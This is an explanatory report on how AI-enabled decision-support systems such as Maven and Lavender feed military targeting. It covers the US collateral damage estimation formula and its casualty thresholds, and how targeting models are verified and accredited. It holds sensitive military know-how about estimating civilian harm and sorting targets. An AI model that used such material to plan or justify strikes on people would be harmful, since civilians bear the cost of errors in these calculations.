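# Human Approval of Automated Targeting Calculations: Review, Authority and Accountability

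## What is being calculated, by what kind of system, and under what law?

Military targeting is the process of choosing people and objects to attack, matching weapons to them and striking. It has always involved calculation. Staff officers work out where a target lies, what size of bomb will destroy it, how many civilians nearby the blast is likely to hurt and which of several targets matters most. Computers have done some of these calculations for decades. Software that learns from data is newer. Such programs pick out vehicles in drone video, score people by how closely they resemble known fighters, or write up the case for a strike. Officials who describe this software usually add that a person approves the strike.

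### The targeting cycle

Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle. The US version has six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of which weapons would work, the commander's decision, the strike, and an assessment of the result. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several national doctrines into four phases and point out that the phases overlap and sometimes occur in reverse order. The strike takes place in one phase, but the decision to use force can originate in any earlier phase. Armed forces use the cycle for both deliberate targeting, which covers strikes planned in advance, and dynamic targeting, which covers targets that appear, or that commanders approve, at short notice, typically within the current day.

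Suppose a commander wants to stop missile fire on a port. The commander sets this aim. Blanchard and Bruun judge that software support for setting aims at this level is still more aspiration than practice, although wargaming software may influence them indirectly. Software can contribute a great deal to the next stage, target development. In detection, a computer-vision model scans satellite images and marks shapes that resemble missile launchers. In identification, it classifies each shape as a launcher or a fuel truck. The system then attaches coordinates and may use intercepted calls or radar tracks to link the vehicle to a known enemy unit. If the evidence fits, the software proposes the vehicle for attack, a step known as target nomination, and ranks it against the other nominations.

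Software can nominate people as well as vehicles. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly combines phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person. It marks the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

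The next task is to choose a weapon. Software can match the launcher with an available aircraft and munition, and Blanchard and Bruun mention a US startup that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, purportedly trained on material that included military doctrine and the law of war. This choice also affects the collateral damage estimate, a standard calculation of the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects near the target. The commander then makes a decision based on a file. A language model can draft much of it, including the intelligence summary and, reportedly, the legal justification.

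Once the commander has approved the strike, software can track the target until the weapon arrives. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. After the strike, software can help assess the damage, and a launcher that survived may go back on the target list.

These outputs differ in how far they go towards a decision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts them into description, prediction and prescription. A set of coordinates is descriptive, a forecast that the launcher will return to a certain shed at dusk is predictive, and a ranked list or a proposed bomb is prescriptive because it recommends an action. One platform may produce all three kinds on the same screen.

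### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person who decides on the use of force. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, using target profiles that people programmed beforehand.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the safety measures differ as well. With an autonomous weapon, designers and commanders limit the types of target, the area and the duration in advance, or keep a means of switching the weapon off. The safety of a decision-support system depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard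 a wrong output.

The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself, so changing a setting moves the same equipment across the boundary. Within decision support, Wood and colleagues distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Both can make the same mistakes, but a nomination is much closer to a killing and lets people offload the morally and legally weighty work of choosing who might die.

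How easily an officer can check a result also depends on the technique the software uses. Older decision-support systems follow fixed rules. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and an officer who doubts it can redo the calculation. An officer cannot do the same with a model that has learned statistical patterns from millions of images. The officer can look at the image again, if it is available and there is time, but it is often hard to trace how the model got from the image to the label "launcher".

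### The three legal rules

Every approval must satisfy three rules of the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified that treaty but accepts the core of all three rules as binding, though it differs on some details.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A force may bomb a workshop that repairs tanks but not the bakery next door. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

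Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A lone sniper on the roof of a crowded apartment block is a lawful target, but bringing down the whole block to kill him would be excessive.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce the harm, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. For example, a commander should attack an arms factory at night, when the school beside it is empty, rather than at noon if the military result would be the same.

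Software helps in applying each rule, but not equally. For proportionality, a casualty estimate supplies one side of the comparison. The law sets no ratio between civilian deaths and military advantage, so a person still has to judge what is excessive. For distinction, the usefulness of software depends largely on the categories that engineers gave the model. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, described an early example in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Microsoft found finer categories too difficult for its algorithm, since an object in drone video may be only three pixels, so it used just two categories, people and vehicles. Even if such a model were right every time it reported a "person", its output would not show whether that person was a lawful target. Manson stressed that the algorithms have since improved.

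Many objects are dual-use, meaning they have both a military and a civilian function. A power station, for example, may supply both an air-defence radar and a hospital. The law has no category between military objective and civilian object. The station counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. On the usual reading, the attacker must then weigh the harm to the hospital's patients under the proportionality rule.

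Separately, "dual-use" also describes systems that have both civilian and military uses, such as a commercial language model or data platform. According to Manson, Clarifai, a New York startup that joined Project Maven early, used its image recognition to spot the concentric circles of wedding cakes for a wedding blog before applying it to weapons of war. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped its policy against "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Suppliers can restrict how customers use these systems through their terms of use, but what a force may do to a dual-use target depends on the rules on attack.

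### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven is one of the most widely discussed decision-support systems. The Pentagon founded it in April 2017, under Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, because its analysts had more drone video than they could watch. By 2019 the footage from the Middle East exceeded four million hours. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the project was supporting operations against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria within its first year.

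Google supplied computer-vision expertise at the start. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. Palantir, a US data-analytics company, then took the leading role and built the interface that became the Maven Smart System. Manson says that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others make the AI itself. In a message quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* (2026), the Marine Corps calls the system a "government-owned, contractor-operated commercial software platform".

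Use of Maven has grown quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). NATO acquired a version in March 2025 (Il Foglio, 2026, *Trump over dinner with Amodei*). Manson counted more than 25,000 accounts in March 2026, and by September a Pentagon official put the number of personnel using the system above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of these people presumably have no part in strikes. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), a profile of the Pentagon's AI chief, lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among Maven's newer uses.

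For targeting, Maven combines satellite imagery, drone video, infrared and radar data, intercepted signals and location tags. Manson compares the display to "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots, each labelled with its coordinates, its elevation, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. Bloomberg's earlier reporting, as summarised by Nadibaidze and colleagues, also describes yellow boxes around potential targets such as ships or bases, and blue boxes around no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. Manson says the AI also helps match a target with the weapon that the US considers most appropriate. The United States announced that it had struck a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, but Manson does not attribute that figure to AI alone.

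The role of commercial language models in Maven is harder to establish because the work is classified. The fullest public account is a BBC report of 5 October 2026, available on MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Multiple unnamed sources told the BBC that Claude, the language model of the US company Anthropic, was embedded in Maven. Some said that analysts used Maven to organise satellite and drone imagery, and that the data then went into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. One person, who had seen a Palantir demonstration, said that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Military Times states that Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, but it names no source for either claim, so both need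 more support before they can be relied on.

Accounts also conflict over when Claude left the system. The Pentagon had ordered its removal after Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 10 September 2026 Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that all Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC's sources said that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, including in military operations against Iran. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, supported the Pentagon's account in an interview reported in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026), and named models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements. Michael and Sankar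 spoke on the record but have an interest in a smooth transition, while the sources who contradict them are anonymous. Outsiders therefore cannot say with confidence which model contributed to a given target file in the summer of 2026.

### What "a human decides" leaves open

US Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that American forces had relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. She said the system helped find potential targets but did not decide whether to strike, and that people double-checked its recommendations. When Poland's defence ministry bought Maven in 2026, it said the decision to act always stays with an authorised human, according to Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir*.

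Even if these statements are entirely accurate, they may reveal little about how much control the person has. In the missile launcher example, the officer who approves the strike sees a map on which a model has marked some vehicles and not others. Months earlier, an engineer may have set how confident the model must be before a box appears. The ranking puts this launcher near the top of the list, where the officer will look first. If nobody has entered a new clinic in the no-strike data, the map shows no blue box around it, and the officer has no particular reason to ask about it. Blanchard and Bruun observe more generally that target-ranking software influences which potential targets its users see and focus on. Wood and colleagues add that the way a recommendation is presented can incline people to accept it, even when the formal decision remains entirely theirs.

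Commanders have always decided on the basis of what their staff put in front of them, so filtering did not begin with AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. Software may improve the filtering, because it can search more data than any staff could read and could map the critical infrastructure around a target more completely. But a commander can ask an analyst why she thinks a vehicle is a launcher and what made her hesitate, and may get no comparable explanation from a learned model. An error in such a model can also recur in every list that depends on it.

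The conditions under which an officer approves a strike matter as much to governance as who makes the decision. An officer who can open the original imagery, check its date and refuse without penalty has real control over a strike, while one with a coloured box, a one-page brief and two minutes has much less, even though a human decides in both cases.

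## How is the civilian casualty estimate behind a strike worked out?

When US officers consider a planned air strike, their file normally includes a collateral damage estimate. Sometimes the estimate is just "low". In harder cases it gives a number of expected civilian casualties, which has helped determine how senior the approving official must be. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction numbered CJCSI 3160.01B, is the fullest public account of how US staff produce the estimate. The Pentagon originally restricted the instruction to official users but has since released it.

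A newer edition has replaced it. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites edition 3160.01E, dated 31 July 2024, which does not appear to be public. The school, which trains US targeting staff, still teaches the five levels of analysis found in the 2015 edition, so the basic structure has probably not changed. Details may differ, and the Pentagon says it dropped one important element, the casualty threshold, in 2018.

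### The five questions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff centre the method on five questions that staff must answer before an attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
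5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Identifying the target falls under the principle of distinction, and looking for a less harmful weapon is a precaution. The last question involves both a legal judgement about proportionality and an administrative one about the level of command.

The analyst who prepares the estimate only confirms that other staff have identified the target, which they do during target development and again before the strike. If they have not, the process stops. In a footnote to the question about identification, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. By the military's own account, then, most of these incidents result from an error made outside the calculation.

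Misidentifying a target also distorts the estimate. The casualty worksheet has lines for civilian places near the target, for civilians inside a dual-use target and for known human shields. It has no line for other civilians inside a building that staff have classed as purely military. If staff mistake a clinic for a headquarters, the estimate will include people in the houses next door but not the patients in the clinic.

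### How the "low" and "high" calls work

The analyst outlines the target on an image and draws a hazard area around it. The distance from the target to the edge of this area comes from reference tables, which a joint technical group produces and accredits. The analyst then checks the area for collateral objects, meaning civilian or protected things such as houses, schools, clinics and power lines. If there are none, the assessment is normally "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise, it is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level.

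Level 1 uses a single radius, wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 the most important and complex step, because the later levels depend on the information the analyst gathers in it. The analyst includes every structure, however small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a building without a roof. Level 2 adjusts the area to precision-guided weapons in general, and level 3 adjusts it to the particular weapon planners have in mind. Level 4 considers how nearby buildings are constructed and imposes stricter conditions on the attack. At level 5 the analyst estimates casualties.

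Suppose a farmhouse stands inside the level 1 area around a radar station. The call is "high", which at this stage means only that the analyst must look more closely. At level 3, the farmhouse may fall outside the smaller area for the chosen weapon, and the call becomes "low". That result holds only for the weapon and conditions the analyst examined, so someone has to redo the analysis if planners switch to a larger bomb.

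Such restrictions can reduce the attack's chance of success or put the aircrew in more danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore present the method as a way to balance the risks to civilians, the mission and the attacking force.

Civilians can still be at risk after a "low" call. At the first three levels, the hazard area ends where an unprotected person standing in the open would have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 instead uses a less than 1 percent chance of a set degree of blast damage to nearby buildings. It assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls give them some protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff justify this assumption by saying that nobody can accurately predict where people in transit will be. Someone walking past the target may therefore be in more danger than a level 4 "low" suggests.

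Some targets go to level 5 regardless of the earlier analysis. They include all dual-use targets, targets where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields, and sites that could release a toxic plume that planners cannot prevent. The final estimate can be "high" only at level 5, although an intermediate call can be "high" at an earlier level.

### The casualty formula

At level 5 the analyst applies one formula to each affected place:

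casualties = (affected square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the building's total floor space multiplied by the share of the building within the hazard area. The analyst estimates this share to the nearest 5 percent. Population density is the expected number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a table with a row for each kind of place, such as a school, a hospital, a restaurant or a warehouse, and columns for day, night and special occasions such as religious holidays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces these tables for different regions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction contains only a blank table.

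The casualty factor is the share of the people present who are likely to become casualties, a term that covers the injured as well as the dead. It has two possible values. Broadly, it is 1.0 for dual-use targets, open-air places and buildings close to the explosion, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer part of the hazard area reaches. The analyst adds up the estimated casualties, includes any known human shields and rounds up to a whole number.

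Here is an example with invented numbers. A building near a target has 6,000 square feet of floor space, half of it within the hazard area, so the affected area is 3,000 square feet. Displaced families live there day and night, at a density of 8 people per 1,000 square feet. With a casualty factor of 1.0, the estimate is 3 × 8 × 1.0, or 24 casualties. But if the building used to be a warehouse, the database still lists it as one, and the table gives warehouses a density of 1 person per 1,000 square feet, the same formula gives 3 casualties.

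Under the 2015 rules, the analyst then compared the total with the casualty threshold for the operation. With a threshold of 10, an estimate of 3 counted as "low" and the decision could stay at the lower level of command. An estimate of 24 counted as "high", and the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated it. A single entry in the worksheet therefore changes who must approve the strike, even though the same families are in the building.

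Other entries can have a similar effect, as these invented variations show:

| How the worksheet describes the building | Affected square feet | People per 1,000 square feet | Casualty factor | Estimate | Call with a threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 3,000 | 8 | 1.0 | 24 | High |
| Warehouse | 3,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 3 | Low |
| Housing, in the outer part of the hazard area | 3,000 | 8 | 0.25 | 6 | Low |
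| School | 3,000 | 8 by day, 1 by night | 1.0 | 24 by day, 3 by night | Low, night attack only |

Because the factor has no value between 1.0 and 0.25, a small difference in a building's location can cut its estimate by three quarters. The school is rated "low" because the 2015 rules accepted a target if its estimate met the threshold at any one time of day and the attack took place then. The form records the precaution of attacking at night in a single line.

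Analysts can work out the estimate without machine learning. Candidates at the Joint Targeting School have 90 minutes for the practical exam if they use an electronic worksheet, or 105 minutes with a calculator. They must score at least 80 percent in both the practical and written exams, and are introduced to the automated software only afterwards. NATO and several allied countries, including France, Canada and Australia, run the same course. An officer who doubts an estimate can therefore ask any trained analyst to redo the calculation.

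The inputs are harder to check. A building's function comes from a database or an analyst's reading of an image, though a computer-vision model could also supply it. If the model labelled the families' home a warehouse, the arithmetic would be correct and the answer would still be 3. Recalculating would give the same result, so a reviewer would have to look at the building again to find the mistake.

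Better software could also improve the inputs. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who now advises the Dutch civilian-protection organisation PAX, told Defense Daily in 2021 that his colleagues used old census figures to plan strikes on Iraq in 2003. He later worked with a US university on tools that could combine mobile-phone data to show when people were in an area. The 2015 method already allows for better inputs. Where staff have watched a place and know how many people use it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the analyst to use the observed figure instead of the one in the table. The refined estimate is valid only while that knowledge is up to date.

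### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the method's values are not "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data", and that nobody should present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. Yet with a threshold of 10, a lower commander can approve a strike with an estimate of 10 but not one with an estimate of 11, even though the underlying figures are not precise enough to distinguish the two.

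The estimate accounts for a weapon's ordinary inaccuracy but not for malfunctions. It also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars, although analysts should include a foreseeable crowd at a football match or a parade. It does not cover secondary explosions, which occur when a strike sets off fuel or ammunition at the site.

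A US strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017 shows how much harm such an estimate can miss. According to the Pentagon, as reported by Defense Daily, the bomb killed two snipers in a building in the al-Jadidah neighbourhood and set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. The standard calculation would have left out the secondary explosion, and it could have included the civilians only if someone had known or assumed they were there.

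Estimates also go out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call them "perishable" and expect commands to use images no more than 90 days old. A joint force commander may extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. An analyst who has no image under 90 days old must warn the commander of the additional risk. Recent images show new buildings more reliably than new uses for old ones, because displaced families can quickly move into a warehouse without changing how it looks from above.

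Time pressure weakens the estimate further. In dynamic targeting, a forward observer or the aircrew may produce a quick "field" estimate, usually by voice, from the same concepts and reference tables. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a "degraded mode" that increases the risk, and they ask staff to document it for later review. They also say the method does not restrict self-defence and should not be the sole reason to hold fire on a lawful target. Some weapons, including tank guns and many aircraft guns, need no formal estimate, though the law on distinction and proportionality still applies to their use.

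Some of the simplifications raise the estimate. The technical group rounds up its hazard distances, the density tables use standard maximum occupancies, and the analyst rounds up the total. But leaving out pedestrians and secondary explosions lowers the estimate. The only way to learn which effect is larger is to compare estimates with the actual civilian casualties from strikes.

Garlasco told Defense Daily that the military never checked its predictions against actual deaths because it had stopped investigating on the ground. He argued that this can lead commanders to hold back when estimates are too high and to cause needless deaths when they are too low. A Pentagon spokesman, Mike Howard, said that civilian casualties have so many causes that it is generally not practical to isolate the effect of one tool. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the non-profit group CNA who had written a study of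 civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said that predicted and actual harm did differ and that the Pentagon needed statistics on how well its estimation software performed. Howard's point may hold for a tool's effect on total casualties, but investigators could still compare the estimate for a strike with the number of people it hurt, at least where they can reach the site.

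### What became of the casualty threshold

The formal US name for the casualty threshold is the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who took part in early drone operations over Afghanistan, described the threshold's origin to Defense Daily. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war, a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house with four other people. Gersten's unit believed the four were bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida said nobody could prove it and stopped the strike, and Omar escaped.

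Some months later US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to set limits on expected civilian casualties in advance. Gersten gave the example that if the limit was six and four bystanders were present, the commander could go ahead and the lawyers could stand down. The limit was 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. For much of Barack Obama's presidency it was zero for most targets, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. Important targets had higher limits, and Gersten put the figure for Osama bin Laden at 30.

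Commanders could request a higher limit. Gersten recalled that during the campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a limit of 15. He said Austin agreed every time and told him to do what he thought best. His account covers only his own requests.

In 2018 the Pentagon removed the threshold from its doctrine. Howard told Defense Daily that officials had not found such values "to be either effective or useful", and the Pentagon listed their removal among the lessons of the war against the Islamic State. In 2021 officials were still discussing whether to bring the numbers back or adopt a non-numerical alternative.

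Removing the threshold from the estimation method may have changed less than it seems. In the 2015 system, the Secretary of Defense or the President normally set the threshold in the rules of engagement for a particular operation, and the method only covered how analysts should apply it. These officials may still have been able to set a threshold for later operations. The 2024 edition is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it restored the threshold to the method. Analysts still estimate casualties, and the Joint Targeting School's three-hour lecture on level 5 is the longest in its course.

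### Do the numbers displace judgement?

Critics fear that a threshold becomes a fixed measure of acceptable harm, which the law does not set. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that proportionality is a judgement about a particular attack in its context, whereas a threshold is a number fixed beforehand. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the strike may need no further approval, and a commander can come to treat the legal question as settled. Civilians then figure in the decision mainly as a number above or below a limit. Dorsey holds that the judgement should be difficult because lives depend on it.

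Dorsey expects AI to reinforce this tendency. Software can produce casualty estimates faster and for many more targets, and it may present them as optimised results that discourage questions. People can also anchor on the first figure and adjust it too little when they learn something new. A commander who has seen an estimate of 3 and then hears that families may have moved into the warehouse might raise it to 5 or 6, when the right answer is 24. Dorsey grants that such software can also help protect civilians, but concentrates on the risks.

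The wording of the 2015 instruction gives this argument some support. In the general list of questions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask both whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander needs to decide. When they repeat the question at the start of the level 5 chapter, they ask only about the higher commander. The chapter restates the proportionality rule soon afterwards, so the omission has no legal effect. But an analyst who follows the steps ends up comparing two numbers, and the form has no space for the military advantage.

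Gersten similarly described a number meant to end an argument with lawyers. Dorsey also cites an Israeli operator who told +972 Magazine that forces in Gaza could bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, killing up to 20 civilians, without special permission. The operator added that proportionality did not exist in practice. If this anonymous testimony is accurate, a limit on delegated authority had become a general permission.

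On paper, however, the US threshold determined only who could approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. Even with a threshold of 10, three expected civilian casualties could be excessive if the target were a single guard at an empty depot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also say that the estimate is one of several inputs and that others may outweigh it. The objection is therefore strongest as a claim about how people behave when they have a number.

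Defenders of thresholds expect the opposite effect on behaviour. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, told Defense Daily that a threshold forces officials to discuss how much civilian harm they will accept before a campaign begins. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, thought numbers especially important in air campaigns, where the people who order strikes have little contact with the population below. He said there was strong evidence that lower thresholds lead to fewer civilian casualties. Casualties before and after the US relaxed its rules at the end of 2016 are hard to compare, though, because the battle for Mosul was moving into crowded districts at the time, and casualties would probably have risen there under any threshold.

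Some officers object to thresholds for a different reason. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Defense Daily that a limit of zero is far stricter than the law and can prolong a war, which gives a group like the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Gersten thought no fixed number could allow for the confusion and speed of combat. Like Dorsey, both men wanted to leave more to the commander's judgement, but they expected commanders to use it to carry out strikes that a low threshold would have blocked or delayed.

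The telephone calls to Austin are consistent with both sides' theories. If a superior approves every request, the threshold seems to add only a delay. But an officer who has to wake a four-star general will probably not do so for a doubtful target, and his account does not include the strikes he never proposed. Records of how often commanders rejected strikes with estimates below the threshold would be more informative. Regular rejections would suggest that commanders kept judging proportionality for themselves, while almost constant approval would support Dorsey's concern. No such figures appear to be public.

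Garlasco made a more basic criticism, telling Defense Daily that the threshold served little purpose because nobody could trust the estimate that staff compared with it. If he is right, a threshold of 10 might have allowed strikes that hurt 2 people or 40. It could not have reliably limited the harm commanders could cause, and they would have had no good reason to rely on it instead of their own judgment.

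## Who checks the model before anyone relies on it?

A commander who reads "3 expected casualties" on a form cannot audit the software and tables behind the number. Other people have to do that beforehand, in a process the US military calls verification, validation and accreditation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) sets the rules for this process and covers models, simulations and their data wherever they support the department's decisions. It does not mention AI, but it defines a model as a physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process, which is broad enough to include many AI systems.

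### What the three words mean

In verification, testers determine whether a model matches its developer's description and specifications. In validation, they determine how accurately it represents the real world for its specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for that use.

A tester can verify the electronic worksheet for the casualty formula by entering the figures for the building with the displaced families and checking that the answer is 24. Validation is harder because it requires evidence about how many people such buildings hold and how many of them a blast injures. If the true number is usually nearer 40, the worksheet passes verification but is inaccurate. The accrediting official must then decide whether an error of that size is tolerable for the task, so an accredited model can have known errors.

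The tolerable error depends on the task, so accreditation applies to a specific use. The Department of Defense expects a detailed statement of that use, including the class of problem, how staff will apply the model and what kind of output it produces. Suppose a blast model understates the reach of every bomb by a tenth. A purchasing office could still use it to compare two bombs, since it understates both by the same proportion. But an officer who used it to decide how close to a school a bomb may fall would put the children at risk.

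Accreditation also applies to a particular version of the model, though the instruction establishes this less directly. The record must identify the tested and accredited version, but no rule states that accreditation lapses when the version changes. We infer that it should lapse, at least after a change that could affect the results, because the evidence on file then describes a version that staff no longer use.

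The record must also contain the date of the checks, who was responsible for them, the acceptance criteria, and the sources and dates of the data. Testers summarise the model's limitations, assumptions and risks, and the record includes the accrediting authority's name and decision. A reviewer could then find out years later which population data an estimate relied on. The Pentagon lets its organisations adjust the depth of the checks to the importance and risk of the decision, so a reader who knows only that a model was accredited can infer little about how thoroughly it was tested.

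Several bodies share the decisions. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether models represent foreign forces accurately, and the services and commands do the same for their own forces. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain, including man-made features. The organisation that uses a model must ensure that the model is accredited for that use. The instruction does not name a final authority specifically for information on where civilians live, work and gather, even though a casualty estimate depends heavily on it. It also does not require the accrediting authority to be independent of the developer.

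### The weapon-effects tables

The process is easiest to follow in the tables that supply the hazard distances for collateral damage estimates. The tables come from the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, which the Pentagon chartered in 1968. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions, describes the group's recent work in *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*. The group's manuals are the Pentagon's only source of data on the effects of non-nuclear weapons. They cover how a weapon causes damage, how vulnerable a target is to it, and how accurately an aircraft or launcher can deliver it.

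The manuals are now largely software, with more than 18,000 user accounts. One program predicts damage to the target and another estimates collateral damage. DOT&E reports that the group's tools and data supported more than 500 strike packages in the 2025 fiscal year, including attacks in Yemen and on Iranian nuclear sites. An error in a shared table could therefore affect many strikes.

That year the group published version 2.4.2 of its main weapon-selection program for accreditation, along with a review of whether the US could share it with foreign partners. This version added security updates and improved connections to another targeting program. Even modest changes like these can lead to a new accreditation decision. Developers also finished version 2.5, which had a revised data set. The instruction implies that approval of 2.4.2 would not cover 2.5.

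Engineers can test the physical part of these models with real explosions. The group has been detonating munitions in the ground and beneath structures to measure debris, craters, ground shock and blast pressure, and it uses the results to improve and validate its prediction methods. Researchers sometimes deliver a model before validating it, as they did with an initial model of the brain injuries that a large blast could cause to nearby friendly troops. They scheduled its verification and validation for the following fiscal year.

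No comparable experiment can show how many people will be in an apartment block on a particular day. According to Garlasco, the military also did not check its past estimates against actual deaths. On the public evidence, predictions of the explosion's effects are much better tested than assumptions about the people nearby.

### Following one change through the system

Suppose, using invented numbers, blast tests show that fragments from a bomb fly farther than the tables list, and engineers raise its hazard distance from 60 to 75 metres. A farmhouse 70 metres from the target now falls inside the hazard area, and the call for that bomb changes from "low" to "high".

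The Department of Defense requires verification and validation throughout a model's life, including for models modified on its behalf. The engineers would therefore record a new version, with the source and date of the new data. Testers would check that the program uses 75 metres wherever it should and doesn't substitute an old or default value when an entry is missing. Default values can lead to deaths, as in the 2002 artillery accident at Fort Drum, New York.

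To validate the new distance, the testers should compare it with blasts that the engineers did not use to set it, because a model will usually match the data it was built on. For simulations that replace live weapons tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) explicitly forbids validating a model with the data used to create, fit or train it. The manual does not govern targeting tools as such, but the same reasoning applies equally well to them.

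The new version then needs approval. The instruction does not explicitly say when a new accreditation is required, so the following steps are inferences. The developer should notify the bodies responsible for validation and accreditation, and the accrediting authority should decide whether the new version is acceptable for estimating harm to civilians. Someone must also tell the analysts. The Pentagon requires its organisations to make test results available to one another, but the instruction does not require anyone to warn people who have already used the old value. An estimate that an analyst completed last week with the 60-metre distance would still look finished, even though the new distance puts the farmhouse within reach of the fragments.

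Other changes call for different tests. The retests and notices in this table are also inferences from the instruction's definitions.

| Change | What testers should check again | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard distance for one bomb | The calculation, buildings near the old and new limits, and separate blast data | Analysts with open or approved estimates for that bomb |
| New source of population data | Samples of real occupancy by type of building and time of day | Analysts and approving commanders in the region |
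| New version of a calculation program | Old cases, which should change only where the developers intended | All users, and the owners of connected programs |
| Retrained image-recognition model | The full set of independent test images, divided by place, season and type of object | Everyone who uses its labels, including labels the developers did not mean to change |

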